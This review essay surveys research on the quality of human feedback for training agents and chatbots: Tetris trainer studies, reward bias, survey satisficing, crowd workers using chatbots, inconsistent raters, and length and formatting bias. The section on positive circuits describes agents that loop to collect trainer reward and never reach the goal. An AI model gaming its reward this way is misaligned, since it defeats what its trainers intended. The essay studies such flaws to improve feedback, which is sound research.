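Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, expected trainers to satisfice. Their main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent seemed to be doing reasonably well. People who thought they were only commenting would not have this reason to stop, and might unknowingly train a better agent.

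To test this, the researchers told 27 students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback. They told another 30 to critique a recording of a learning agent. They saved what the agent had learned every 80 moves, up to move 720, and tested each saved version on 20 games.

The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. An experiment that is too small can also produce this result, so the researchers calculated how much better the data fit "no difference" than a range of possible differences. The ratio was 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance, and a ratio above 3 usually counts as substantial evidence for no difference.

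The expected difference in satisficing between teachers and critics did not appear, but both groups could still have reduced their feedback by the same amount as the agent improved. The result also covers only one short session, in which participants were told to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move.

### An agent that played worse when feedback fell

In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to keep trainers engaged by making the agent misbehave. They also changed the instructions to ask for reward or punishment only when the trainer felt it was necessary. The new wording alone seems to have lowered the usual rate of feedback, since trainers of an ordinary agent responded less often than trainers in the first experiment.

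The experiment had three groups. In the first, 19 people trained an ordinary agent that always made the move with the highest prediction. In the second, 30 people trained an agent that tended to choose worse moves when they gave feedback less often. The program measured feedback frequency with a running average that gave each move one-fifth of the weight of the move after it. If someone had responded to every move, one move without feedback lowered the measured frequency from 100% to 20%, and a second in a row lowered it to 4%. The agent then chose at random among five moves, ranging from the one it ranked best to the one it ranked worst, and was more likely to choose bad moves when the frequency was low.

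The third group, also 30 people, controlled for the effect of bad moves in general. Each person's agent made bad moves at times set by the feedback record of someone in the second group, so the timing was unrelated to whether that person's own agent was receiving feedback.

In the full sample, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents had learned to clear more than ten rows, because an agent that already plays badly can't visibly misbehave. This left 10 people in the reactive group, 16 in the ordinary group and 10 in the control group. Trainers of reactive agents gave more feedback than trainers of ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The researchers conclude that misbehavior can increase feedback, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

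The harm to learning is clearer. Ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than those in either of the other groups. In the tests, every agent made the move it ranked highest, so the bad moves during training did not directly lower their test scores.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agents to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when they needed to tell the best from the second best. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. The researchers propose separating these explanations by relabeling all the recorded moves with one fixed scoring rule, so that any remaining difference would come from the moves rather than the trainers, but they do not report doing this.

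### More feedback and worse agents

Showing people information about the agent is a less provoking way to hold their attention. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) compared three Tetris displays in an online experiment with 51 people, who could train their agents as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game, another also saw a graph of the rows cleared in each game, and a third saw the game with a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

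| Display | People | Feedback, compared with the game only | Rows cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | | 926.5 |
| Performance graph | 16 | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty graph | 19 | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback. The agents' final scores did not differ significantly from those in the plain-display group (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), although the three groups stayed in the same order during training. The experiment is good evidence that a display can increase feedback, but only suggestive evidence that the uncertainty graph made the agents perform worse.

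The way the program calculated uncertainty makes that harm plausible. It compared the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, and weighted their distances d from nearest to farthest:

uncertainty = 0.55·d₁ + 0.30·d₂ + 0.15·d₃

Pressing either key on a new kind of board lowered this number, even if the trainer had misjudged the move, so people could press keys just to shrink the bar. They did give feedback on a wider variety of boards, and those who were more selective trained better agents.

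Li and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation. They took the feedback from people who had seen only the game, added random rewards or punishments to some of the moves that had received none, and trained new agents on the result. With random feedback on 25% of those moves, the agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those in the uncertainty group. Random feedback on 50% gave a closer match late in training, after the agents had stopped improving. The simulation shows that random key presses could produce the result, but not that people pressed at random.

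The researchers connect their findings to the management saying "you get what you measure", because people tried to improve whichever measure they were shown, the agent's performance or its uncertainty. In the uncertainty group, more empathetic people tended to train worse agents (r = −0.73), perhaps because they wanted to help an agent that seemed unsure. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested, so it may be a coincidence.

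Competition had a weaker effect. In the museum experiment, some visitors saw how their agent ranked against the agents of family or friends training beside them. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, report that showing ranks increased feedback slightly but did not significantly improve the agents. Their 2016 analysis of the same experiment, which considered several factors together, found a significant improvement (p = 0.035), especially among the best trainers. The benefit is probably small if it depends on the choice of analysis.

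### The bias toward positive reward

People who train agents also give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or in a driving game called Mountain Car. Rewards outweighed punishments for 45 of them, and the two totals were equal for the remaining person. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten rows a game gave more reward than punishment.

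Some of this reward may be advice about what to do next. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people taught a simulated cook to bake a cake. People rewarded objects they wanted the cook to pick up, such as an empty bowl, although they had been told to give feedback only on past actions. The cook learned better once the researchers gave people a separate way to offer guidance.

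The bias does little harm in TAMER, which picks the move it predicts will earn the most immediate reward, but it can ruin an agent that maximizes reward over the long run. Such an agent usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and distant rewards count more as γ rises, until at γ = 1 they count as much as immediate ones.

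Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step toward a goal and no feedback when the agent steps back. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those rewards are worth about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Walking straight to a goal 19 steps away is worth about 17, because the rewards stop on arrival. The agent therefore does better by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. If the trainer gave −1 for every backward step, the loop would be worth about nothing.

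They first looked for this fault in models of the feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers. With γ = 1, agents trained on any of the models performed as badly as the task allowed, yet collected more predicted reward than agents trained with γ = 0. Both groups of agents used the same models, so the failure came from what the agents maximized. But the trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with another kind of agent.

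Knox and Stone had Mechanical Turk workers teach a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. At γ = 0, all the trainers gave mostly reward, but at 0.99 and above, most gave mainly punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 said the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and only punishment worked. Although trainers adapted to the agent, 35 of the 42 sets of feedback still contained at least one positive circuit.

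One solution is to use a low γ. Another is to send the robot back to the start after it reaches the water, so that arriving no longer ends its chance to receive reward. In a second experiment with this change, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, but those with a high γ were better at finding another way when the researchers blocked the usual route. Of the successfully trained agents, 9 of 19 did so at γ = 0.99, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. However, agents did much worse when the program mainly updated its estimates for squares near the robot, as many programs for larger tasks do.

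### Trainers who watch and raters who don't

Several of the findings about trainers depend on the trainer seeing the learner, but paid raters of language models seldom see what their judgments change. A rater can't decide to stop once the model seems good enough, respond to its misbehavior, or switch to punishment when reward has no effect. The maze trainers were also paid crowd workers, not volunteers, so they probably adapted their feedback because they could watch the robot.

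In the critique experiment, the students who believed they were watching a recording gave as much feedback as the teachers, and it was just as useful. This makes it less likely that raters become careless simply because they think their judgments have no effect. But the students still saw an agent playing a game and improving, which is probably more engaging than hours of unrelated prompts.

The bias toward positive reward largely disappears in preference comparisons, because a rater who likes everything still has to choose one answer. The bias could return if developers asked raters for a separate reward after each step of an answer and added up the rewards, because answers with more steps would tend to score higher.

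The effect of displays is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what people see about their own work. Showing raters how many comparisons they have completed may lead them to do more comparisons without doing them more accurately. The effect of the instructions may carry over too. If changing the wording can affect how often students press a key, it can probably affect how often raters call two answers equally good, where the interface offers that option.

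In the Tetris simulation, each agent learned from one person's feedback, so random key presses did more harm than random choices between equally good answers would do in a large dataset, where they average out. But if raters shared a habit of settling close cases by length, the effect would not average out.

A Tetris trainer who loses interest stops pressing keys, and the original TAMER program learns nothing from the lack of feedback. But a paid rater who loses interest still has to submit a choice to finish the task, and that choice looks the same in the data as a careful one.

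## Satisficing: doing enough for an answer to be accepted

Survey researchers have the same problem, because respondents must give an answer whether or not they have thought about the question. In 1991 Krosnick proposed that answering a question well takes four steps. A respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgment, and picks the option that best fits the judgment. Doing this carefully for question after question is hard work, so many respondents put in less effort.

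In what Krosnick called weak satisficing, a respondent goes through all four steps but cuts the memory search and the judgment short, perhaps by choosing the first option that seems reasonable or by agreeing with whatever a statement asserts. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips those two steps and picks something that will pass as an answer, such as by giving every item the same rating, saying "don't know", endorsing the status quo or choosing at random. None of these answers proves that a respondent was satisficing. In a survey with thirteen rating scales, Krosnick and Duane Alwin found that 42% of respondents gave nine or more items the same rating, but some of those ratings may have been sincere.

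Satisficing is more likely when the question is difficult, when the respondent has little ability to answer it, and when motivation is low. Preference comparisons can meet all three conditions. Two long answers about tax law are hard to compare, the rater may know no tax law, and the rater may have little motivation to choose carefully without ever learning which answer was right. Motivation also tends to fall as a questionnaire goes on.

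A rater comparing chatbot answers searches the text more than their own memory, but can cut the search short in the same way. Weak satisficing might mean reading the first lines of each answer and choosing the one that looks more thorough, while strong satisficing might mean clicking on one without reading either.

A rater who makes some effort can do more damage than one who clicks at random. Suppose careful raters choose the long, wrong answer about the Suez Canal 27% of the time. If 30% of the raters click at random, the share choosing that answer rises to 34%, and the majority is still right. If the same 30% always choose the longer answer, the share rises to 49%, and the majority is wrong once such raters make up just under a third of the group. They are also harder to catch than random clickers, because someone who always picks the longer answer never contradicts an earlier choice.

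But some workers do more than the minimum. In Hata and colleagues' threshold experiment, workers scored far above the lower threshold, at least on easy questions.

### Making honest work as cheap as faking

*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) compared crowd workers' ratings of 14 Wikipedia articles with ratings by experienced Wikipedia administrators. Workers scored each article from 1 to 7 on its writing, accuracy, neutrality, structure and overall quality. They also had to write what improvements the article needed, mainly so that the researchers could check whether they had looked at it. They earned 5 cents per article.

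Almost half the comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None" or "well written", and one asked for more pictures in every article. The researchers flagged 123 of the 210 responses because the comment was useless or the rating took less than a minute. Eight of the 58 workers supplied 73% of the flagged responses.

Workers were paid 5 cents per article, which gave them an incentive to rush. A worker who took the median time of 90 seconds earned $2 an hour, and one who finished in 30 seconds would have earned $6 an hour if the work was accepted. Kittur and colleagues had to identify the invalid work before rejecting it.

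In the redesigned task, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and summarize it in four to six keywords before rating its overall quality and explaining the rating. The researchers could check the counts and keywords, and a worker who had produced them already knew the article well enough to rate it. Inventing believable answers would have taken about as much effort as doing the work.

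| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 (p = 0.07) | 0.66 (p = 0.01) |

The drop in invalid comments is too large to be chance, but the evidence that the ratings themselves improved is much weaker. With only 14 articles, the difference between correlations of 0.50 and 0.66 could easily arise even if both groups of raters were equally good. The redesigned task also had more ratings per article (about 20, against 15). The extra time workers spent on it includes the time spent counting. The researchers did not assign workers to the two versions at random, so the workers most determined to fake answers may have skipped the redesigned task. The average worker rated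 2.2 articles in the redesigned task, down from 3.6.

According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers first summarize in one sentence what the user wanted. They then compare four answers, note at least three ways the answers meet or miss the expected behavior, score each answer from 1 to 7 and justify their choice in writing. A reviewer can check the summary against the prompt but has no similar way to check whether an answer should have scored 5 or 6.

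### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the finished model's performance is a late and noisy indication of any one rater's effort. When a comparison has no right answer, a partial substitute is to check whether raters give the same judgment when they see that comparison again.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's scores for chatbot answers to ordinary and safety-related questions, and some people scored the same answer more than once. PluriHarms, from 2026, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, then looked for raters who had scored both. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

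By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the more consistent raters must have supplied most of the pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because their prompts had equivalent meanings, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

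Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt very differently. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to preferences the rater made up on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Only four cases suggested confusion or careless reading, such as a rater who gave 47 and then 1 to a chatbot that had just repeated the prompt. The last case involved a real but unsettled opinion.

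This classification can't establish how hard the raters tried. The researchers inferred the cause largely from the content, and a rater who wasn't reading would also score a greeting erratically. In Krosnick's terms, someone who has no opinion but answers anyway to satisfy the task is close to satisficing.

In PluriHarms, raters with above-median consistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other raters did. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two groups. If both groups contributed equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points. Filtering also flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

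Filtering out inconsistent raters can reverse a result without making it more accurate. A rater who considers most of the prompts mildly risky will use the middle of the scale, where scores can move in both directions. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, even without reading any of them, and Krosnick lists identical ratings as one sign of strong satisficing. The filter could therefore keep a rater who made no effort and remove a thoughtful one with a minority view.

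Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering probably would not exclude one recognizable social group. But it would remove more of the people who are permissive about harm, and some of them may have good reasons for being permissive. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

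Vague criteria cause a different problem. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will disagree even if each is consistent. Clearer instructions might help, but removing inconsistent raters or getting raters to put in more effort would not.

### Handing the task to a chatbot

The survey respondents Krosnick described had to take their own shortcuts, but raters can now paste the task into a chatbot. Kittur and colleagues' defense of asking raters for keywords about an article is also weaker now, because a chatbot can produce plausible ones in seconds.

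Early evidence that crowd workers were using ChatGPT came from summarization, a task well suited to chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human summaries written before ChatGPT existed, and applied it to 46 new summaries. It classified 21 as synthetic, or 15 with a stricter threshold. It classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

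Later estimates range from 1% to 84%:

| Source | Work studied | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 33–46% |
| Same lead researchers, second paper | 168 summaries on Prolific, July 2023 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey about drones, 50 people on Prolific, summer 2025 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Same survey, 49 people on Mechanical Turk | 84% |
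| Sehgal and colleagues | 712,930 submissions of all kinds on Prolific, 2022–2026 | 1% |

The lowest estimate has the most direct evidence. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time. They counted a submission as AI-assisted if ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer part of the task, whether or not the study allowed AI use. Although 68% of the workers had submitted AI-assisted work at least once, only 1% of submissions were AI-assisted, and the rate did not detectably rise over more than three years.

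That figure could be too low, because three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not have those records. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT. The summarization studies deliberately chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so their higher figures do not contradict this one.

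*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) relied on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. Its Mechanical Turk figure may reflect the platform as much as the behavior of ordinary workers, because 41% of participants there, and none on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

Chatbot use is also concentrated among a few workers, as were the invalid ratings of Wikipedia articles. In the data that Sehgal and colleagues analyzed, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. So even if average chatbot use is low, a preference dataset rated mostly by a few people could contain many assisted ratings if those people use chatbots.

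The problem extends beyond writing. About half of the chatbot-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI.

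Requests and obstacles reduce crowd workers' use of chatbots but don't end it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) assigned 720 people on Prolific to nine versions of the summarization task. With no restrictions, estimated chatbot use was 27.6%. Directly asking people not to use chatbots lowered it to 24.0%, and adding an obstacle, such as showing the abstract as an image, lowered it to about 16%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect.

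These measures can make the remaining work worse. Among summaries that the program classified as human, those written after a direct request kept less of the essential information. Summaries that it classified as synthetic kept more than the human ones (40% of the keywords, against 31%), but they were more alike. That might be acceptable for summaries, but when collecting preferences, many copies of one chatbot's opinion can't replace the opinions of many people.

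When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, nobody who was asked not to use AI was suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 people who weren't asked, but these groups are too small to show that the request worked.

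Suspected chatbot users were also less likely to answer a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly (67%, against 91% of the others), even though the leading chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest inattentively. A rater could do the same with a preference comparison, so a polished justification may accompany a random choice. Checking for fast responses may not catch such people, since the suspected users took a median of ten minutes and the others six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

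Programs that complete a whole survey without a person need a different countermeasure. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. The check would not catch a person who watches the video and then pastes the survey questions into a chatbot.

### Chatbots rating chatbots

None of these prevalence estimates covers contractors who rate chatbot answers for AI companies. The evidence on them is mostly journalism, which documents that the practice exists but not how common it is.

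International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarizes an investigation by the news site 404 Media. Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects said that people had been removed for using AI. Mercor, a firm that supplies many of these raters, said its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Choosing at random is strong satisficing, but deliberately picking the worst answer is sabotage, which would push a reward model in the wrong direction rather than just add noise.

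Workers give different reasons for using chatbots. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes interviews with *New Scientist* in which one worker blamed poor pay and short contracts. Another, afraid of losing the income, first used a chatbot to check work against the guidelines and eventually put everything through one. At least at first, that worker wanted to avoid mistakes, not simply to save effort.

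Some projects let raters use chatbots. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a collection of preference data and reward models, raters could consult search engines and leading chatbots. Chatbots also checked the more objective comparisons in advance, though raters still read the answers. A rater who uses these tools to look up when the Suez Canal opened may judge better than one without them. But if many raters accept the same chatbot's judgment, they will repeat its mistakes.

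### Reported pay and time limits

Working conditions can affect all three of Krosnick's causes. A short time limit makes a comparison harder, poor training leaves the rater less able to judge it, and low or uncertain pay may reduce motivation.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, so these figures do not describe chatbot raters alone.

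Other raters earn much more. Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). A listing for generalists who review AI output offered $50. Higher rates don't guarantee stable conditions, though. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert on a project for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. Futurism reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of data workers, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

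These reports describe working conditions but don't measure how those conditions affect labels. The workers know the tasks, so their belief that they have too little time to be accurate is relevant evidence, but nobody compared their rushed judgments with unhurried ones. A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning raters different time limits or rates of pay for the same comparisons, including some for which experts had already established the better answer.

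The available data do not consistently show that low pay and long tasks lead workers to use chatbots. Xu and Malkin found no more chatbot use in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one at the same hourly rate, though with only 50 people in each group they could have missed a moderate difference. In the much larger dataset of Sehgal and colleagues, chatbot use was more common in longer tasks, but also in better-paid ones. The better-paid tasks may have been harder, which would give even well-paid workers a reason to use a chatbot.

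## Length and formatting as cues to quality

The lens model describes how people infer a quality they cannot observe from visible cues, such as an answer's length or headings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, trace the model to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and apply it to people rating chatbot answers. Each cue has some true relation to quality, and the judge gives it some weight. Judgments go wrong when the weight doesn't match the true relation, for example when a judge relies heavily on a cue that has little to do with quality.

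Using a cue is therefore not an error in itself. Suppose that, across many pairs of answers, the difference in length ds has a correlation of ρ with the difference in quality dq, and both have a standard deviation of 1. By reading, the rater forms an impression x of the difference in quality, and v is the variance of the error in that impression. If all of these follow bell curves and the reading error is unrelated to length, the best estimate is:

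estimate of dq = [(1 − ρ²)·x + ρ·v·ds] / (1 − ρ² + v)

If the correlation between length and quality is ρ = 0.3, a careful reader whose impression has noise variance v = 0.1 should give a weight of 0.90 to the impression and 0.03 to length. For someone who skims, with v = 4, the best weights are 0.19 and 0.24. The skimmer is therefore right to rely on length, and any mistake was in skimming. But if longer answers are no better on average (ρ = 0), raters should give length no weight, however little they have read.

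### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues estimated the weights that people actually give to such cues. They used PRISM, in which each participant scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this equation:

rating = conversation + model + position + (weight × feature, added over the twelve features) + error

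The conversation term absorbs everything that the answers to one prompt have in common, such as an easy question or a generous rater. The model term absorbs each model's average appeal, so length gets no credit if people like a long-winded model for its accuracy. The position term does the same for the place where an answer appeared on the screen. The weights are in rating points per standard deviation, which is a typical difference in the feature among answers to one prompt:

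| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance (similarity in meaning to the prompt) | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off, repetition or invented dialogue) | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, but scores in a typical conversation ranged over 52 points, so other factors mattered a lot too. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

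The length weight is still an association. The model term controls only for each model's average quality, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, length will correlate with higher ratings even if raters ignore it. None of the features measures whether an answer is correct. Because the equation holds constant the number of names and numbers per 100 words, a longer answer contains more of them in total, and part of the 5.56 points may be a reward for that extra information.

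In later turns of the conversations, people rated two answers from the same model, which allows a closer comparison. The length weight fell to 1.84 points, perhaps partly because two answers from one model differ less in length. The weights from the first turn correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of pairs, only slightly better than chance.

Participants also rated their chosen answer on several qualities. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful and creative. The density of names and numbers had almost no relation to perceived factuality. These results fit the lens model, in which people infer informativeness from cues such as length. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for specific qualities, could produce the same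 pattern.

### People who asked for shorter answers

The answers in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words, and a length limit cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. In participants' written feedback, Chen and colleagues detected a request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of people and a request for shorter answers from 7%. Their detection rules caught only about a fifth of the requests an independent reader found in a sample, so the true shares are probably higher.

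People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. For each rated conversation, the researchers scored this preference from the person's other conversations, as the share with requests for shorter answers minus the share with requests for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in this score lowered the length weight by 0.78 points. The reduction was 0.68 points when they counted only earlier conversations, so the requests weren't merely reactions to the answers that people were rating. This suggests that people were at least partly aware of how length influenced them.

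More general statements of preference were much less informative about length. Before chatting, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but their relative priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length. On average, people who prioritized a quality also did not give more weight to the text feature that the researchers had chosen to represent it. The priorities did predict ratings when the researchers measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. People could apparently name the qualities they valued, but this revealed little about the cues they used to judge those qualities.

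The reasons people gave for individual choices had the same limitation. They were strongly associated with perceived quality (a standardized association of 0.55) but barely with the difference in length (0.03). When raters explain that they chose an answer because it was "more informative", a developer may still not know how much its length contributed to that impression.

People also differ in how much they reward length. Relative to the usual spread of each person's scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven scores longer answers lower. Identifying those people would take more data than PRISM has, because participants had a median of six conversations and estimates from two halves of a person's conversations barely agreed.

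### Votes on public comparison sites

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure" were also more common in the preferred answers. Visitors showed no similar preference for emojis or links.

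These are raw averages, so a strong model that happens to write long, formatted answers could produce the whole pattern. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, but this fell to 11.0% when the analysis included a constant for each model to account for its overall strength.

After controlling for the model and the other measured features, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, emojis with 3.3% and lists with 1.7%, though the result for lists was not statistically significant. In an otherwise even contest, 8.3% higher odds means winning 52% of the time instead of 50%. Because bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, these figures don't isolate the effect of adding any one feature. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered only formatting, leaving out length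 and language, bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds.

The length association was much stronger among shorter answers, at 44.6% below the median length compared with 6.3% above it. The median was 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), many times the length of a typical PRISM answer, which may help explain why length mattered so much in PRISM. The association may weaken because extra words add less useful information as an answer grows. People may also notice an extra hundred words more easily when both answers are short.

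Length also matters little by itself in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on it and report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that length and other individual features had weak effects, although combinations of them influenced what the models learned. Many of these choices depend on whether the assistant should have refused a request, which could reduce the effect of length.

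Associations with other cues also differ between datasets. Varied vocabulary was one of the strongest correlates of winning in the French votes (16.8% higher odds), but it had almost no relation to ratings in PRISM. The association with bold text ranged from 63.7% for politics to 15.0% for education, and for translation it was negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Bold text also mattered less when visitors voted after more than one turn. Its association fell from 15.8% after one turn to 3.1% after two or more, while the association for length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%. Perhaps voters rely less on eye-catching cues once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

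Visitors to these sites are not trained raters. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the French site's users as unpaid volunteers who need no account, and acknowledge that some may vote without reading both answers carefully. The votes are good evidence of how the public chooses, but a contractor with written guidelines and a reviewer may weigh the same cues differently.

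### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by giving people two versions of the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length or the use of lists. The model then rewrote those versions to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

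The results support the view that people prefer lists. AI judges chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. If the reward models chose lists as often as the AI judges did, people must have chosen the list in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. In ordinary preference data, where the answers also differ in content, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time.

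The experiment is less conclusive about length, because some of the rewrites also added information. In one example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to 41 words. The longer version was more technical, but it also specified 30 minutes a day and named jogging, cycling and resistance training, so someone who preferred it might have liked either the length or the advice. The example for lists separates format from content better, because it puts nearly the same three benefits into a numbered list. Across all five features in the experiment, which included jargon, vagueness and flattery, people were slightly less likely to choose a version with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12).

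Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, came closer to separating information from padding, but they used GPT-4 as the judge. Answers pasted three times in a row lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be detailed beat the originals, which beat concise ones. GPT-4's preferences therefore seem to have depended on the information that usually comes with length, not on length itself.

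People may judge long answers differently from GPT-4. Someone who reads only the first paragraph won't notice that the third repeats it, whereas GPT-4 processes the whole text. In one example from Hu and colleagues, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 voted for the longer answer and people voted for the shorter one.

### Essays and encyclopedia articles

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review research on assessing essays and other complex work. They warn that graders can agree closely because they respond to the same surface cues, not because they recognize quality. Raters of chatbot answers may agree for the same reason, since they can all see which answer is longer.

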